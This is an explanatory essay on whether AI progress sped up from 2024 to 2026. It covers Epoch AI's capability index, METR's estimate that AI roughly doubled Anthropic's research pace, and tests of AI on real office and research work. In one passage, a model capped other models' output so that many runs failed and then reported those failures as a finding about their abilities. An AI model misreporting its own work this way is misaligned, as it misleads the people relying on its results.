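| Points a year after the bend | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI penalised it for its extra flexibility. The bent line was still favoured, by about 6 to 1 on the stricter of two standard criteria. But the analysis uses only 17 leading models, and the scores of the earliest ones are very uncertain. Epoch AI also did not compare the bent line with a curve that steepens gradually.

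Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, but the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, later than every date in the interval for the bend. The method may explain the mismatch, because it requires the two lines to meet and so cannot represent a sudden jump. If scores jumped in September, the best-fitting bent line would start rising steeply some months earlier.

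### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, allowed for such a jump and compared many more shapes of curve. It used four measures of progress:

- the ECI, with one extra model from 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index built from results on single questions in MATH, FrontierMath and several competitions
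- an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual tasks

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure:

| Curve | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | The pace never changes |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Reasoning models can start higher and improve at a different pace |
| Line with at most one bend | The pace may change once, at a date the software picks |
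| Line with a logarithmic term | The pace rises, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | The pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | The pace rises by a growing amount each year |
| Hyperbola | Scores become infinite on a definite date |

Several of these curves look almost the same over three years of data but diverge widely after that, so Epoch AI scored them on data they had not been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured how far the curve's predictions were from later results, added one more model to the fit, and repeated. The main score was the average error over the following six months.

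A company that releases small updates more often can seem to be improving faster. Epoch AI checked for this by preparing the data in four ways, such as using only major releases or recording the best score available on each day. The main conclusions were the same each time.

Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index clearly sped up rather than following a single straight line. Across the three measures, fitting one line to reasoning models and another to all other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Some other accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so it is unclear whether the pace changed once or is still increasing.

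In 2026, Epoch AI chose the split for the winning curve already knowing how well reasoning models had done. Nobody could have fitted that curve in mid-2024, because those models did not exist yet. The three measures also overlap, since the ECI includes several of the tests in the mathematics index.

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted the results best, so there was no sign of acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained their models for such conditions. But the test has only about a year of results from before reasoning models appeared, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

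### The year when GPT-4 led

Epoch AI updated the ECI part of this work with data from 1 September 2026. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. When the first reasoning models came out, their trend line was already almost 5 points above the other, which equals about nine months of progress at the slower pace.

Splitting the same data into shorter periods makes the role of reasoning models less clear:

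| From | To | Gain in points | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 11.1 | 11 |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 13.4 | 15 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 12.5 | 15 |

The models in the first two rows are not reasoning models. They improved by only 6 points a year on average because their scores barely rose in the first year. In the second year they gained 11 points, not far below the pace of reasoning models. So a good part of the acceleration began before reasoning models or alongside them, which is consistent with the trend steepening in the spring of 2024.

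The flat first year may be partly due to measurement error. GPT-4's score of 126 has a 90% interval from 121 to 130, and its June 2023 update scores only 122. If GPT-4's true score was 121, the first-year gain was nearly 6 points instead of 0.3. Epoch AI's earlier analysis goes back to 2021, so it doesn't rely on this one year. It still found a slower pace before 2024, but the scores from 2021 and 2022 are even less certain.

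### The leading models in late 2026

These are some of the highest scores in Epoch AI's September data, with the best model from each of several companies:

| Model | Release in 2026 | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June | 162.5 | 159 to 166 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April | 161.7 | 159 to 165 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July | 161.6 | 159 to 165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July | 161.1 | 159 to 164 |
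| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July | 157.3 | 155 to 160 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google DeepMind) | August | 157.1 | 155 to 160 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (Alibaba) | August | 156.4 | 155 to 158 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | August | 156.2 | 154 to 158 |

The top four are too close together to rank with confidence.

The best score has since risen to 173, according to Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.5*, which compares that model with others. Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds results, so old scores change too, and Claude Opus 4.5 went from 150 to 152. That shift is too small to explain the new record, which almost certainly belongs to a model released in the autumn. If the best reasoning models had kept to their straight-line trend, the next leader in early December would probably score about 169, with a 90% interval of 165 to 175.

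### Why the pace might have changed

One view is that companies found a better way to train models, which caused a lasting shift to faster but steady progress. The ECI supports this so far. The best reasoning models gained about 15 points a year before GPT-5 and continued at that pace afterward, through June 2026.

The speed-up could also be temporary, because reinforcement learning started from a very small base. Suppose that a model's initial training on text costs 100 units of computation and its reinforcement learning costs 1. Each row below makes the reinforcement learning ten times larger:

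| Initial training | Reinforcement learning | Total | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 100 | 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

OpenAI's charts for o1 suggest that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning brings a similar gain. If so, the first two increases bring large gains for little money, but the third costs more than five times as much as the whole previous model. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total budget, and progress should slow unless gains come from something else.

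Some companies may have quickly passed the stage when they could scale up reinforcement learning with little extra computation. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for o3 took about a tenth as much computation as its initial training. For Grok 4, released in July 2025, its estimate ranged from a tenth to an equal amount. If other companies were at a similar point, progress should have slowed in late 2025 or 2026, but it did not slow on the ECI. This weakens the argument but does not refute it, because companies can also make reinforcement learning more efficient or build much larger data centres.

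A third possibility, which Epoch AI warns of, is that the speed-up is real but mostly limited to mathematics and programming. The three measures that sped up draw heavily on those two fields, where reinforcement learning works best because a program can check the answers. The gains from GPT-4o to o1 on GPQA Diamond were similarly uneven, large in physics but small in biology. The ECI includes other kinds of tests, such as story writing and questions about videos, but Ho and colleagues think their selection leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

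WeirdML complicates this view because it is also a programming test, yet its trend is flat. This suggests that it matters whether companies train models for a particular kind of task, not just whether a program can check the result.

These explanations can all be partly right. Tests in fields such as law, medicine or design would help show how much each one accounts for, but few such tests cover enough generations of models.

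### A scale without equal units

All of this assumes that a point on the ECI always stands for the same amount of progress. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of general AI ability, including the ECI, has equal units, and that it therefore makes no sense to ask whether ability itself is growing faster.

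Equal differences in exam scores don't necessarily reflect equal differences in skill, unlike degrees on a thermometer, where the step from 10 to 20 is as large as the step from 20 to 30. If three students score 40%, 60% and 80%, their order is clear, but the two gaps in skill may not be equal, because some questions may be far harder than others.

The ECI uses an S-shaped function to convert test scores to a scale, and the choice of function determines how much a given gain in score counts. On a test with a slope of 1, a gain from 50% to 73% counts as one unit, and so does a gain from 88% to 95%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which makes the first gain more than three times as large as the second. The line fitted the scores equally well, so the data can't be used to tell which function is right.

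Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because changing the function mainly affects small differences between models, not the broad trend. A bigger problem is that the tests changed at the same time as the models. Many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024 on, and Lewis found that their slopes were on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older tests. If the index came to depend more on the skills that reasoning models are best at, those models would pull ahead on it even if their other abilities improved no faster than before.

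METR's time horizon may have a similar flaw. Its task set combines very short software tasks with a separate set of longer ones, and the trend steepens at about the point where models have mastered the short tasks and begin to succeed on the longer ones. The longer tasks probably separate models more sharply, since one mistake in a long chain of steps can ruin the result. If so, the two measures could both show an acceleration in 2024 because they share this flaw. WeirdML kept the same tasks throughout and showed no acceleration, as this explanation predicts.

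Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since a real acceleration could produce the same pattern. A bias in the tests towards reasoning models also doesn't easily explain the 11 points that the best models without long reasoning gained between February 2024 and February 2025. Such a bias should have made these models look worse, unless they too had become unusually good at mathematics and code.

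Lewis's wider argument does not depend on what happened in 2024. On METR's scale, the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. If every hour of horizon represented the same amount of ability, this one update would have been a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, it is about 1.3 doublings. The ECI rises in a roughly straight line while the horizon in hours grows exponentially, but the two largely describe the same progress in different units. Whether AI ability is growing steadily or exponentially therefore depends on the units chosen.

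People's impressions don't settle whether progress sped up. In a version of the index that goes back to GPT-3, the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.6 times the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many users felt that the earlier step was larger. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that the scores for old models are unreliable. If the index's units are arbitrary, there may be no fact about which step was larger.

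### Which claims survive

A claim passes Lewis's objection if it would remain true however one stretched or squeezed the scale, as long as the models stayed in the same order:

| Claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 on these tests | Yes, it needs only the order |
| A model first scored above 69.7% on GPQA Diamond in September 2024 | Yes, it needs only a test score and a date |
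| Kimi K3 reached its level about four months after the leading model did | Yes, it compares dates at which models passed the same level |
| METR's time horizon doubled in a given number of months | Yes, as a claim about human working time on METR's tasks |
| The pace of progress nearly doubled in April 2024 | No, it compares the sizes of gains at different levels |
| GPT-5 was a bigger step than GPT-4 | No, for the same reason |

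The claim about Kimi K3 is useful because it measures the gap between companies in time, which stretching the index's scale would not change. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, was the first model to score higher than Kimi K3, which came out about four months later, in July. The exact gap is uncertain because the scores are uncertain.

Rankings can still mislead as evidence of speed. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, and no later model has led for much more than three months. These durations do not depend on the index's scale, but leads can shorten without faster progress if companies split large improvements into smaller releases or compete more closely.

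The finding about 2024 also has some practical value, whatever a point on the index is worth. Extending the line for models without long reasoning gives a best score of about 144 in June 2026, but the actual best was 162, and Claude Opus 4.1 had already reached the projected level in August 2025. Anyone who relied on the older line would have expected much lower scores on dozens of tests.

Lewis recommends asking narrower questions whose answers have their own units, such as how many security incidents AI causes or how much customers will pay for a better model. Both numbers depend on much besides ability, but it is clear what a doubling of either means.

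## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and help train newer models. If this makes the next model arrive sooner, and that model helps even more, progress can keep getting faster, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. On Epoch AI's public index, the best models kept improving at about the same pace from GPT-5 until June 2026, so the evidence of a new acceleration comes mostly from inside the companies.

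### More computation and better algorithms

A new model can be better because its developer used more computation to train it, or because the developer used that computation more efficiently. Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = training compute × gain from better algorithms

If a company trains this year's model with four times as much computation as last year's and its methods are six times as efficient, its effective compute has grown 24-fold.

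In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues estimated roughly this sixfold figure for a typical year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train one year takes about 10²⁵ the next. According to Epoch AI, the researchers combined the trend in ability with data on how much computation went into each model, then estimated statistically how much of the gain came from computation and how much from better software.

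Outsiders often have to estimate how much computation was used to train a model, and their estimates for Anthropic have been too high. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. In many cases the number was far lower, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. If these overestimates have grown over the years, outsiders have attributed to computation some gains that came from algorithms.

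Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in AI ability in recent years, though he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

The two factors are also hard to separate, because many new methods help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that is worth a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. Someone who tested it only in small runs would miss most of its value, and a company limited to small runs would never get that value. Davidson thinks this distorts the companies' own estimates only slightly, because they probably measure progress every few months, and the size of their runs changes little in that time.

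### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse data. The team did not try Anthropic's unreleased models.

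The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes internal benchmarks and unreleased models. An unreleased model has no launch date, so its place on the timeline is the day when most employees could start using it. METR compared growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
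|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made almost two years' worth of progress in one year. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The scores alone are therefore compatible with almost no acceleration.

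METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own trend could be the better guide to its progress.

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's narrower conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and not everyone on the team agreed with it.

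Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can judge the argument from AECI scores themselves, but they have to trust METR that the hidden evidence supports a figure near 2 rather than 1.4.

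The difference between "almost 2" and "2" matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace due to AI as a warning sign. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research much faster but had not yet doubled its speed. A fuller version, which METR was allowed to read, put the central estimate just below 2, according to Brinsa. Anthropic suspected that this estimate was too high rather than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

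### A single jump or a faster trend

Much of the apparent acceleration comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. By Anthropic's figures, it scored 5.8 AECI points above the trend line through the company's earlier leading models. That line rose by 13.6 points a year, so the gap equals about five months of progress. Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model released nine days later, scored only about one point above the line.

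One unusual model can greatly change an estimate of the pace. Anthropic estimated that growth became 1.86 times as fast if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd lists several reasons why the jump might not last. It could be a fluke. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and may simply have caught up. Or the company may have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount, which would bring future gains forward without speeding up later progress. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large.

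The two readings predict different scores for later models. Suppose the old trend was 15 points a year:

| | Gain after one year | Gain after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 15 | 30 |
| Old trend plus one jump of 6 points | 21 | 36 |
| Lasting increase to 1.9 times the old pace | 28.5 | 57 |

The jump alone makes the average pace 1.4 times the old one after one year and 1.2 times after two. A trend line fitted to a short period can exaggerate a jump in the middle of it, so the two readings are harder to tell apart with a year of data than the table suggests.

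Unreleased models therefore matter greatly. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be explained by a single step at Mythos and no other change in pace. Mowshowitz says that adding the recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and rules out this explanation. The claim that it is ruled out is too strong. METR found that the internal models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump, but it also noted that Anthropic had progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

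Newer data support the same conclusion as the internal models. Kaplan's December charts include unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic has released. If Mythos had been a one-off, gains of that size should have become rarer again by then. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

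### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and everything else for 0.2. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

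Anthropic's employees disagreed on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they tried far more ideas with AI. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Anthropic's own tests show how AI could speed up its own development. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, describes one in which Claude must make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The experiment measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that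 of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, although the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

People had chosen the goal and the scoring in both cases. Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher's choice had sent an investigation off course, and asked models what they would have done next. Opus 4.5 made a better suggestion than the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Because the judge was another Claude model and the sample included only bad human choices, the results are weak evidence of whose judgement is better overall, but they do suggest that Claude's judgement improved. Anthropic said that large gaps remained in Claude's ability to choose what to work on.

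### Why doubling the pace could take ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that the required gain in research labour is about tenfold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The calculation has three steps:

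1. Cotra assumes that overall progress means growth in effective compute, and that training compute keeps growing at its old rate. All of the extra growth then has to come from algorithms. With the example rates from above, effective compute normally grows 24-fold a year, 4-fold from computation and 6-fold from algorithms. Twice that pace is two years' growth in one, or 24 × 24 = 576-fold. Computation still supplies only 4, so algorithms must supply 144. Growth of 144-fold in a year is 2.8 times as fast as sixfold growth, because 6 multiplied by itself 2.8 times is about 144. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, then widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
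2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computation for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important, so that the pace of discovery is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). If only labour increases, it has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up. For a speed-up of 2 to 3 times, that means 4 to 9 times as much labour. For 2.8 times, it means about 7.7.
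3. Cotra also assumes that each improvement is harder to find than the last. Growth in staff and computation used to make up for this. At a faster pace researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more help just to hold the new pace. This is why Cotra raises the estimate to about 10.

To illustrate the last step, suppose each sixfold gain takes 20% more research effort than the one before, and growth in staff and computation supplies 20% more effort each year. That growth sustains one sixfold gain a year. At 2.8 gains a year, the effort needed would grow by about 66% a year. After six months, maintaining that pace would require a labour gain of about 10.6, up from 7.7.

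Cotra compares a tenfold gain in labour to every researcher having ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. Having ten times as many researchers would usually add less, because a team of ten seldom gets ten times as much done as one person.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. In this table, each row after the first changes one of them and leaves out the third step:

| Assumption | Labour gain needed |
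|---|---|
| As above | 7.7 times |
| Algorithms supply 80% of normal growth in effective compute (on a logarithmic scale) instead of 56% | 5.1 times |
| Overall progress is 1.4 times as fast instead of twice | 2.9 times |
| Labour counts for two thirds of research and experiment compute for one third | 4.6 times |
| Labour counts for one third and experiment compute for two thirds | 21 times |

Anthropic once linked a doubling of overall progress to a 40-fold productivity gain in its staff surveys. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises Anthropic for not publishing the model behind this figure. In Cotra's framework, the 40-fold figure would follow if labour counted for only about 28% of research, which is conceivable if computation is as important as Kaplan thinks.

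Cotra notes that the tenfold estimate fits an informal poll in October, in which Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. The poll is weak support because staff voted with emoji in the company's Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. People may also feel much faster at their own tasks even when the whole project is waiting on a training run or short of computing power.

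The same formula can also estimate overall progress from the labour gain. In a poll in March, the median researcher reported a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview, though Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. Without the third step, a fourfold gain would make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. Anyone who finds a tenfold gain implausible therefore has a reason to believe one of METR's lower figures, or to think AI caused less of the speed-up.

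### Faster pretraining at OpenAI

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training and before any reinforcement learning. Lower is better, and the measure does not depend on a choice of benchmark questions. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed collection of its own code.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. The later rate is about seven times the earlier one. METR gives a range of 4 to 10 times, but progress on capability tests sped up much less, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

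Loss and ability can move separately because most of the gains from reinforcement learning never show up in the loss. Kaplan made this point with OpenAI's own models, whose figures appear in Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |

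GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by up to 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below the reasoning models, o1 and o3. So a sevenfold change in how quickly loss falls doesn't mean AI is improving seven times as fast.

OpenAI also found a change in 2026 using a different measure, so the acceleration METR measured is less likely to be only a quirk of Anthropic's index. OpenAI's result doesn't show what caused the change, because larger models or better training data would also lower the loss, whether or not AI had helped produce them.

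### Google DeepMind's steady index

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more computation and organisational investment.

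The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu said AI helped researchers design, train and debug new models, but he did not claim that the process ran by itself (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

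The two statements can both be true, because Kavukcuoglu was talking about how much AI contributes to progress, while the October report was about whether progress had become faster. AI can contribute a great deal to progress without speeding it up if each improvement is harder to find than the last, as Cotra assumes. A lab might then need more help from AI every year just to keep its index rising at the same rate.

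Three of the four Gemini 4 models may also have come out too late for the October analysis, and AI's contribution may have grown by then. But four releases in five weeks are weak evidence of faster progress, because a company can release several versions of similar work at different sizes and prices. The steady index is better evidence than the release schedule or a remark in an interview, though outsiders cannot check the index.

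Google DeepMind's report is harder to reconcile with METR's findings at Anthropic. AI wrote most of the code at both companies (more than 80% at Anthropic by May), so that alone cannot explain why Anthropic sped up and Google DeepMind did not. Anthropic may have had stronger models for research or used them more fully. Part of its acceleration may also have been catching up with the others after its slow period before late 2025. The two companies also use different indices, and a point on one may not represent the same amount of progress as a point on the other.

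Epoch AI's public index offers a rough check on the whole industry. Its best score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 173 by early December 2026. If the model with that score came out between September and the start of December, the leading score rose by 17 to 22 points a year, compared with about 15 before. That is 1.2 to 1.4 times the earlier pace, closer to METR's figure for all developers than to its figure for Anthropic. The index does not cover unreleased models.

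## How the scores compare with real work

Nearly all the evidence on the pace of AI progress comes from tasks written as tests. In 2026, several organisations also measured how well AI does work that people needed done anyway.

### Epoch AI's own office work

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six AI models in November on real tasks from the work of Epoch AI's staff. None met the institute's standard for its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

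*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round of tasks based on jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. A model has to gather background information and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch AI grades the result with a rubric, a list of requirements it would also apply to an employee's work. The score is the share of requirements met, and 100% means Epoch AI could safely leave the task to AI.

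The October leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch AI would have rejected every result or asked for changes if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In another, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite receiving many examples of Epoch AI's graphics, whereas a staff designer made a simple one. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

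A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI is about two thirds of the way to doing these jobs, because the requirements it meets may be the easy ones. An all-or-nothing standard can also hide progress for a long time. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
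| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real requirements are not independent, since a model that misunderstands a task will fail several at once, but the general pattern should hold. An improvement from 65% to 80% lets Epoch AI hand over hardly any more tasks, while one from 90% to 99% lets it hand over most of them. The November result is therefore good evidence that AI cannot yet do these jobs alone, but it doesn't show much about how quickly AI is improving at them.

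The choice of tasks also keeps the results low. Epoch AI dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If it drops every task that AI masters, AI will always fail the remaining ones. The dropped task is a sign of progress, because in February AI had failed every task from his own job that Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to give it.

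### Tasks that need judgement

METR's update of November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks with no automatic check. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. They found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Both skills matter for research. Somebody has to decide what is worth measuring and whether an argument holds up, and reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such decisions. METR had noticed a similar weakness in Claude Mythos 5 in June. On an open-ended research task, the model chose poorly which measures of success to use and which information to prioritise. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) says the early answer from another test, InnovationEval, is "no".

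Models are improving at designing tests, though. A year earlier, METR rated their designs "clearly below the bar", but it rated those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR, or the two findings would conflict. Two verbal ratings aren't enough to calculate a rate of progress, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of task to remain hard to establish.

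### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI measured how often agents complete the tasks that its own researchers give them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports these success rates without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

On METR's tests, by contrast, the best public models of the autumn could reportedly complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

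Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

Agents that fail more than half of the longer tasks can still be very useful. OpenAI asked 101 people what share of their team they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. In interviews, however, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop".

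Naam argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR 80% time horizons, which gives 26.7 hours for the frontier in September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

Naam also says the gap is widening. From June to October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend implied, and more slowly than in AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress.

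The ratio of 133 exaggerates the gap between METR's tests and real work. When Naam uses the converted scores of the companies' own models instead of those of the whole frontier, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The figure of 26.7 hours also looks too high. It would correspond to a 50% horizon of 107 to 160 hours at METR's usual ratio of four to six between the two horizons, but reports on GPT-6 Astra imply a 50% horizon of only 40 hours or so. Naam's criticism is therefore stronger against extrapolations of METR's trend than against METR's measurements.

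### Why the internal horizons are so much shorter

A gap of 33 times is still very large. Some of it probably comes from differences in what the two kinds of horizon measure.

One difference is who the models are compared with. METR times contractors who are new to the code, and in its own check they took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. OpenAI sorts its tasks by the estimated time "a human" would take. If that means a researcher who already knows the code, a 12-minute task at OpenAI might take one of METR's contractors between 1 hour and 3 hours 36 minutes. This alone would reduce the gap from 33 times to about 2 to 7 times.

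METR's tasks come with complete instructions, whereas a researcher may ask for something vague or for an experiment that cannot work. If a quarter of the requests at every task length were impossible, no agent could succeed more than 75% of the time at any length, so every agent's 80% horizon would be zero. Impossible requests would affect the 50% horizon much less. Naam lists impossible tasks among critics' objections.

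Human help further complicates the comparison. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that a person had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Some of these interventions must have rescued a failing agent. In other cases, the researcher may have changed the request or wanted a quicker answer, and the agent might have finished alone.

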